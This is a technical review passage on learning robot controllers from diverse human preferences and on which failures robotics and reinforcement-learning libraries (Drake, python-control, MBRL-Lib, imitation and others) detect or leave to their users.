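If people want different things, a designer can fit more than one reward, but studies of "diverse" preferences do not always test this case. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 annotators who all used the same true reward but differed in how often they erred, how much weight they gave to the end of a clip and how readily they declared a tie. With these annotators, PEBBLE's return on Walker fell to about half of what it achieved with a perfect teacher. One reward was still enough, because the annotators had the same aim. Strongly constraining the reward model's internal representation, and giving more weight to the more confident of several models, recovered almost all of the lost return.

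*PrefMoE* uses labels from real crowds. It contains four smaller reward models, called experts, and a network that decides how much weight each one gets for a given clip:

$$\rho(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k(\sigma)\,\rho_k(\sigma),$$

where $\rho_k(\sigma)$ is expert $k$'s score for clip $\sigma$ and the weights $g_k(\sigma)$ add up to 1. The assumption is that different criteria matter for different kinds of clip. With labels from 100 annotators, the average score on running and walking tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. The benefit was negligible with 10 annotators and the same number of labels, which suggests that it comes from handling disagreement and not merely from having a larger network.

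The weights depend on the clip but not on who is judging it, so each clip still gets a single score. Single scores cannot represent a preference cycle or two people's opposite preferences about the same pair, so the model can only fit a better compromise.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do separate people. They have devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind, for which regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation, so a separate controller for every user would be impractical. Their method, PREC, assumes that users fall into a few groups with similar preferences:

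1. Learn a representation of behaviour from everyone's recordings, without using the labels.
2. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
3. Refit each group's reward model to its members' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that small groups do not overfit.
4. Repeat the assignment and refitting, then train one controller per group.

The experiments used 30 simulated users, each with 50 or 100 labels and their own weighting of three qualities, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait. With three or five groups, PREC achieved higher satisfaction than a single pooled controller or a separate controller for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 per cent. These advantages largely persisted when simulated mistakes changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

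Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Their users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, so cycles cannot arise in the data. The designer has to choose the number of groups. A robot that serves several people at once also still needs one behaviour for all of them. In the cup example with three consistent groups, separate rewards would recover each group's ranking but would not determine how to hand over a cup when the robot serves people from different groups together.

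### "Incomparable" as an answer

Forcing people to choose may create some of the conflict. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that people declined to compare, and counted ties as evidence that two clips have equal rewards. Incomparable options are different from tied ones. Suppose a person cannot rank a fast handover against a smooth one. If the two were equal, making the fast one slightly faster would make it better than the smooth one, but if they are incomparable, the person may still be unable to choose.

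In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat this answer as information. They assume that people have several objectives, and that two runs are incomparable when neither dominates the other. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to infer a reward with one component for each objective.

Having several objectives makes the fitting problem harder. The ordinary preference loss is a convex function of the difference between two rewards, meaning that the function curves upwards everywhere and has no false minima. Drago and colleagues prove that with several objectives, no model that meets their requirements keeps this property. They bound the gap between the true and the learned comparison probabilities, but part of the bound does not vanish as the fit approaches its optimum.

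In the cup example, each option beats another on two criteria and loses on the third. If people answered "incomparable" on all three pairs, the cycle would disappear, and the learned reward could score speed, smoothness and distance separately. But none of the three handovers dominates another, so the robot still cannot choose between them until someone decides how to trade off the criteria.

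## What software libraries check and what they leave to the user

Most designers use a software library for LQR, behaviour cloning or preference learning, and its defaults determine which of the failures above stop a run and which go unnoticed. An error stops the run, a warning lets it continue, and an optional check happens only if the user runs it. For many failures the documentation describes no safeguard, though the code may still contain a check.

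### Linearising away from an equilibrium

Drake is a library for modelling and controlling robots. Its `Linearize` function takes a nonlinear system and an operating point and returns a linear model. The point must be an equilibrium, meaning a state and input at which the system's state does not change. The September 2024 documentation gives a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on the rates of change. If the point fails this check, the function raises a `RuntimeError`, which stops the program unless the user has written code to handle it.

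The tolerance is strict. A motionless pole with no input accelerates at $10\sin\theta$, so it fails the test if it leans by more than a ten-millionth of a radian.

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *General Linearization Procedure*, explain the requirement. In a linear model, $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, the state does not change when $x$ and $u$ are both zero, so the origin is always an equilibrium. A first-order approximation exists at any point where the dynamics are smooth, but away from an equilibrium it also has a constant term. For the pole at 60 degrees with no input, that term is 8.66, due to gravity. If it is dropped, the pole in the model stays at 60 degrees with no input.

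Other libraries do not require the operating point to be an equilibrium. python-control's *control.linearize*, in a copy from August 2026, states this explicitly, and the function returns a model that cannot include a constant term. *Linearization in Physics/Mechanics*, from the version 1.8 manual for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, requires only that the point satisfy the equations of motion. Neither page describes a warning.

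In python-control, the input at the operating point defaults to zero, which makes a mistake easy. Suppose a designer wants to hold the simplified pole at 60 degrees, ignoring the cart's position. This takes a constant input of 17.3, and small departures from 60 degrees then obey

$$\delta\ddot\theta=20\,\delta\theta-0.5\,\delta u.$$

If the designer forgets to supply the input, the model's coefficient is 5 instead of 20. With some damping, a gain of 20 on the angle stabilises this wrong model, because $5-0.5\times20=-5$. The same gain fails on the pole itself, where $20-0.5\times20=+10$, so the lean grows.

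Libraries have good reason to allow linearisation away from equilibria, because iLQR does it at every step of a trajectory. iLQR models deviations from a moving reference, so the constant term appears in both the actual and reference motions and cancels. Drake's *linear_system.h File Reference* lists a separate function for arbitrary points, `FirstOrderTaylorApproximation`, beside `Linearize`. It returns an affine model, which is a linear model plus the constant term. The user therefore has to request the more general approximation by name.

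### How far from the equilibrium the controller works

An equilibrium test evaluates the dynamics at a single point, and LQR also uses the first derivatives there. Neither calculation can determine how far from that point the controller works, because that depends on the dynamics elsewhere.

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, uses an example that makes this easy to see:

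$$\dot x=-x+\alpha x^3.$$

For every value of $\alpha$, the rate of change at $x=0$ is exactly zero and the slope is −1. Every version therefore passes the test and has the same linear model, $\dot x=-x$, in which every starting state returns to zero. But for positive $\alpha$ the true state returns only if it starts within $1/\sqrt\alpha$ of zero, which is 10 for $\alpha=0.01$, 1 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.1 for $\alpha=100$. The upright pole also passes the test exactly, and the result does not include the 66.8-degree limit of its linear controller.

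MathWorks makes the simulation program Simulink and the physical-modelling product Simscape. Its Simscape page *Linearizing at an Operating Point* warns that a point can be a steady state and still be unsuitable for linearisation. The page suggests also linearising at several nearby points. If the results differ greatly, the original point is strongly nonlinear or discontinuous.

The suggested comparison would detect the jump in slope where a robot finger is about to touch a box, but it would not reveal the pole's limit. With the input set to hold the pole still at each angle, the coefficient of the lean rises only from 10 to 10.04 between upright and 5 degrees, and the coefficient of the input falls only from 1 to 0.996. By 60 degrees, they are 20 and 0.5. The comparison is useful for choosing a controller's range only if the points cover that range.

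In some libraries, linearising a model over a range of operating points takes little extra code. The documentation of ModelingToolkit, a modelling library from SciML, describes calling the linearisation function in a loop with a different operating point each time. Its example is a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with a restoring acceleration of $10x+2x^3$. The slope of that acceleration is 10 at $x=0$ and 23.5 at $x=1.5$, the edge of the range given for $x$, so the linear model's stiffness would more than double in a loop over the range.

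Simulink users can also test for equilibrium by hand, using simulation. MathWorks' *Check Operating Point* advises running the model from the operating point and checking that the important signals have the expected values and stay steady. This test can mislead for an upright pole with no controller, because the pole is at an equilibrium that the simulation will leave. In the linear model, an initial lean of a millionth of a radian grows to a tenth of a radian in about four seconds.

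Simscape prints a warning when a user specifies a state that violates the constraints among a physical network's variables. The solver also changes the state until it is consistent, "possibly by large amounts", so a user who ignores the warning may end up with a linear model of a different operating point.

For other problems, MathWorks' *Linearization Troubleshooting Overview* recommends comparing the linear model's response with the expected one. The optional Linearization Advisor identifies troublesome blocks. The user defines the expected response, since it depends on the application.

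### Tools that estimate the working range

A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to its equilibrium. Gross, Maywald and colleagues note in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* that LQR usually works only locally on nonlinear systems, so it is important to estimate this region. They add that existing estimation methods work well but may be too slow when time is critical, and that the estimates are hard to verify formally.

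One method is to find a function $V(x)$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every motion that starts inside the set $V(x)\le\rho$. If that set is bounded, a run that starts in it never leaves and converges to the equilibrium. For the cubic example with $\alpha=1$, let $V=\tfrac12x^2$. Its rate of change is $-x^2+x^4$, which is negative for nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1, so the method recovers the true region. Tedrake recommends the LQR cost, $x^\top Px$, as a first candidate for $V$. This formula predicted the cost of the pole's recovery but gave no limit on when recovery is possible. It can help find that limit if the designer checks it against the nonlinear dynamics.

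Drake includes this analysis as an optional function, `RegionOfAttraction`. A notebook for Tedrake's course, available on nbviewer, applies it to the cubic example in a few lines of code. The function returns a set inside the region of attraction, and according to the notebook, much larger estimates are possible. A pole may therefore recover from states outside that set.

Any error in the model also carries over to the result. Tedrake shows that if $\alpha$ could be anything between 0.75 and 1.5, the region that works for every value shrinks to $|x|<\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$. A designer who assumed $\alpha=1$ would wrongly trust starting states with $|x|$ between 0.82 and 1.

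Drake's other relevant tool, `MonteCarloSimulation`, runs many simulations with random starting states or parameters and records a numerical output of the user's choice from each. If a pole is released at rest from a random angle within 90 degrees of upright, it would fall in about 26 per cent of runs, but in none if the user draws angles only within 5 degrees. Finding rare failures takes many runs. When 1 per cent of starting states fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 37 per cent with 100 runs and 5 per cent with 300.

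### Learned dynamics models

MBRL-Lib is an open-source library from Facebook's researchers for learning dynamics models and planning with them. Pineda, Amos and colleagues (2021) write in *MBRL-Lib* that these methods are hard to debug, partly because of how model loss interacts with the control objective. Three of them, Amos, Lambert and Calandra, also co-wrote the study that introduced the term "objective mismatch".

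The library still selects models by the surrogate measure. Its training routine tracks the best model found during training and uses validation scores to pick the best ensemble members. This process could select the altered cart-pole model described earlier.

MBRL-Lib records what a user needs to notice that the dynamics model's loss is improving while the reward falls. According to the PyPI page for *MBRL-Lib* 0.2.0, every algorithm by default writes its results to one file and the model's training record to another, and a separate program plots the rewards. The page describes no warning for this mismatch, so the user has to compare the two files.

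The library also has optional diagnostic tools, most of which require a particular simulator, MuJoCo:

- The Visualizer plots the model's predictions several steps ahead against what the same controller does in the real environment.
- The DatasetEvaluator compares predictions with outcomes on any saved dataset. A user could repeat Lambert and colleagues' comparison of expert, on-policy and grid data with it.
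- The FineTuner retrains a model on data from a better controller, to find out whether the model can represent the states that matter.
- Another script runs the planner on the true dynamics, with no learned model.

Running the planner on the true dynamics helps distinguish planner errors from model errors. If the planner does well on the true dynamics and badly on the model, the model is at fault. When Pineda and colleagues tried this on the half-cheetah, the planner caused a numerical overflow that broke the simulator, so planners can evidently exploit hand-written simulators as well as learned models.

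An evaluation tool may report a predicted return rather than a measured one. D2C, a library for learning controllers from fixed datasets, has an evaluator that runs the finished controller inside the learned dynamics model and adds up the predicted rewards. Its source code correctly describes this as model-based evaluation. If the controller has learned to exploit errors in the model, the score will be inflated. When nobody can run the machine, the score is better than no evaluation, provided the user doesn't treat it as closed-loop performance.

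*RLLBC-Lib* (Frauenknecht, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library of teaching notebooks that covers LQR, dynamics learning and reinforcement learning. The deep reinforcement-learning notebooks run the controller at regular intervals, over a number of episodes the user can set, and save the version with the best closed-loop performance. Students can also record videos, which would show when a controller earns a high return in an unintended way.

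### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The Python library `imitation` contains behaviour cloning, DAgger, preference learning, and two methods that derive a reward from demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL. The main safety check in its documentation, described below, does not apply to behaviour cloning or DAgger and would not detect narrow demonstrations or compounding errors.

Users get protection against compounding errors by choosing DAgger. Behaviour cloning never runs the controller, so a user who gets a low loss with it still has no data on the states the controller itself would reach. The library's examples for other methods get a closed-loop score by calling a function from a companion library, Stable-Baselines3, that runs the finished controller for ten episodes and averages the reward. Users can apply the same function to a cloned controller in a simulator.

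Some robot-learning software separates open-loop from closed-loop evaluation. NVIDIA's *Open Loop Evaluation* documents a command in the mindmap project that compares a trained model's predictions with recorded demonstrations of tasks such as stacking cubes. The page presents this comparison as a useful debugging step before closed-loop testing. Closed-loop testing matters because the robomimic study found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is often far from the best-performing one.

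### Runs that end early

Imitation raises an error by default if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based reward model on episodes of different lengths, because the varying lengths can make training look more successful than it is.

The moment at which an episode ends can reveal the task. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives +1 for every step. A controller that drops the pole after 30 steps then earns 30, and one that balances it for 500 steps earns 500, so reinforcement learning will teach balancing. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the episode ends on success, and a constant reward of −1 teaches the car to get there quickly. In both tasks, the reward model has to learn only the sign of the reward.

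Some algorithms are biased from the start towards rewards of one sign. The documentation cites a result in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. A correction for this bias exists, but episode length still leaks information about the task, which all algorithms can then exploit equally. The documentation therefore recommends episodes of fixed length. Christiano and colleagues also used fixed-length episodes, so that the learner had only human feedback to learn the task from.

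Behaviour cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual steps and never use the length of an episode.

A user can turn the error off by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The documentation lists this as acceptable for studying the bias itself, for testing that code runs, and for tasks where the end of an episode reveals little about the goal. For example, a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube learns little about solving it from an episode that ends when the robot falls over. Even then, the user should disclose that episode endings leak some information.

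The check compares the lengths of the episodes collected so far, so it can miss that a task ends early on success if no attempt has succeeded yet. If a car never reaches the hilltop, every episode runs until the time limit, and the error would appear only after the first success. The check also does not test whether the reward is right. A reward model that leads a controller to move a spoon past someone's mouth passes if every episode has the same number of steps.

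### Preference learning in imitation

imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, in the stable documentation, lists only one source of labels, a simulated teacher that compares clips by the environment's own reward. A June 2026 copy of the newest documentation has the same restriction and mentions human preferences as something that "could be implemented here in the future". A designer with human labels has to write the code that collects them.

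The library's own tests use a simulated teacher with one true reward. This teacher may sometimes choose at random, but it has no cyclic preferences and there are no other teachers to disagree with it, so the tests can't show how the library handles either problem.

The parameter for random mistakes is called `noise_prob`. According to the reference page for imitation's preference module, it is the assumed probability that a choice is completely random. With a value of $q$, the predicted probability becomes

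$$P=\frac q2+(1-q)\,\hat P,$$

where $\hat P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. The default is zero, although the algorithm follows Christiano and colleagues, who used 0.1.

The difference matters when a label contradicts a confident prediction from the reward model. By default, the library lets $\hat P$ fall to about $2\times10^{-22}$, so a single wrong label can add 50 to the loss. With $q=0.1$, $P$ never falls below 0.05 and the same label adds at most 3.0. The default therefore lets a few careless answers strongly influence the fitted reward.

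No setting of `noise_prob` can represent a cycle of preferences, because the clip with the higher reward is still more likely to be chosen for any $q$ below 1.

The library can also train an ensemble of reward models on resampled labels. An optional component then requests labels for the pairs on which the models disagree most. Disagreement between models shrinks as labels accumulate, even if people still disagree with each other. Suppose the designer of the cup example, with its cycle of 70 per cent majorities, asks about every pair equally often. With ten labels per pair, the fitted difference between two options varies across models with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With a thousand labels per pair, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, and every model wrongly predicts close to 50 per cent for all three pairs instead of 70.

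The documentation lists no component that checks for cycles or for disagreement between raters. Disagreement would be hard to find afterwards, because each stored item consists of two clips and the probability that the first is preferred, with no field for who answered. A value of 0.5 could mean that one person called a tie or that two people gave opposite answers.

Cycles in the preference labels are hard to find because the default method draws clips at random. A set of 200 comparisons uses about 400 clips and hardly ever includes all three pairings of any three clips, so the labels contain almost no cycles.

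Drawing clips at random also affects which moments people judge. If an episode has 200 steps and each clip has 100, the default, there are 101 possible clips. The two steps in the middle of the episode each appear in 100 of them, while the last step appears in only one. If the end of the episode determines whether the robot succeeded, the labels will contain little information about it. The documentation mentions this bias and notes that episodes shorter than a clip are never used.

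The library warns users when the recordings contain fewer than ten times as many steps as the clips require, but the example code in both versions of the documentation turns this warning off.

### A demonstration that logs both rewards

A tutorial shows how much the library records when a true reward is available. In imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a controller has to swing up a pendulum, and the reward model learns from 200 synthetic comparisons in six rounds. These are figures from the printed log:

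| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 85% | 96% |
| Learned reward per episode | 32.6 | 56.4 |
| True reward per episode | about −1,200 | about −1,210 |

The tutorial then trains a new controller on the finished reward model. This controller scores −1,348 on the true reward, with a standard error of 114.

The tutorial keeps training very short, so the low scores are not evidence of a faulty reward model. For better performance, the settings recommended in the code comments are 60 rounds instead of 5, and 100,000 steps instead of 1,000 for the final controller. The reward model also changed between rounds, so the rise in the learned reward partly reflects a change of scale. Still, a user who watched only the first two rows would think the run was going well.

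The log shows the learned and the true reward on adjacent lines. It also shows the loss each would have on the same labels, which in the last round is 0.114 for the reward model and 0.008 for the true reward. Neither check would be possible with human labels and a task that has no reward function. The log would still show the accuracy, which in this set-up is measured on the training comparisons. The library sets some comparisons aside for validation only if the user adds a form of regularisation that needs them.

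### What a library can check without knowing the task

Library developers have good reasons to leave much of this to users. Drake's developers don't know how hard somebody will knock the pole, so they can't judge whether a range of 66.8 degrees is wide enough. Developers of a reward-learning library can't know that a spoon should stop at the mouth. Checks based on guesses would block legitimate work, just as applying an equilibrium test to every linearisation would make iLQR impossible. Even warnings that block nothing have a drawback, because people learn to switch them off.

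But a library can run some checks without knowing the true task or having access to the real machine. The imitation library counts the steps in each episode, and its developers thought the result important enough to stop a run. Several other checks need only what the user has already given the library.

A designer who linearises a model in software usually has the nonlinear model too. The library could run the LQR controller on the nonlinear model from increasingly distant starting states and compare the simulated cost with the predicted one. For the pole, the two costs would diverge well before 66.8 degrees. The user would still have to decide which starting states matter, and the comparison would not reveal errors that both models share.

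Algorithms such as PETS collect true rewards during real trials. Software could compare these with the planner's predicted rewards and warn the user when the gap grows, or when the validation loss and the reward both fall. Neither check is possible when learning from a fixed dataset, because nobody runs the new controller.

A user who fits a linear controller to demonstrations can estimate the uncertainty in its gain from the data alone, even when the training error doesn't show it. Statistical software routinely reports this uncertainty as a standard error. Checking whether the loop is stable also requires the dynamics, but a standard error several times larger than the gain is already a reason for caution. Neural networks have no equally simple measure of uncertainty.

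Preference software could store who gave each answer, occasionally repeat a question, and include questions on all three pairs in some sets of three clips. In the earlier example, random mistakes produced cycles in 21 per cent of such triples, and cyclic preferences produced them in 37 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting cyclic preferences would need about 45 triples, or 135 comparisons, to tell these rates apart. That is about two thirds of the tutorial's 200 comparisons, so the test makes sense as an option but not as a default.

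None of these checks can show that the nonlinear model matches the machine or that the reward matches what people want. Someone has to run the controller and judge the result to find that out.

The table summarises the safeguards in the documentation. A dash means that the failure falls outside the library's main purpose.

| Library and version or date | Linearised or learned model | Demonstrations | Preferences |
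|---|---|---|---|
| Drake, September 2024 | Error if the point is not an equilibrium; optional tools for the working range | – | – |
| Simulink and Simscape (MathWorks), undated | Warning for an inconsistent state; optional tools for troubleshooting | – | – |
| SymPy, 1.8 | Nothing found for points that are not equilibria | – | – |
| python-control, August 2026 | Nothing found for points that are not equilibria | – | – |
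| MBRL-Lib (PyPI), 0.2.0 | Optional tools; nothing found that compares model loss with reward | – | – |
| D2C, undated | Optional tool, which scores the controller inside the learned model | – | – |
| mindmap (NVIDIA), undated | – | Optional tool for recorded data, before closed-loop tests | – |
| imitation, stable and June 2026 | – | Error for episodes of different lengths with GAIL and AIRL; nothing found for behaviour cloning or DAgger | Error for episodes of different lengths; warning for too little data; optional ensemble and noise setting; nothing found for cycles or rater disagreement |
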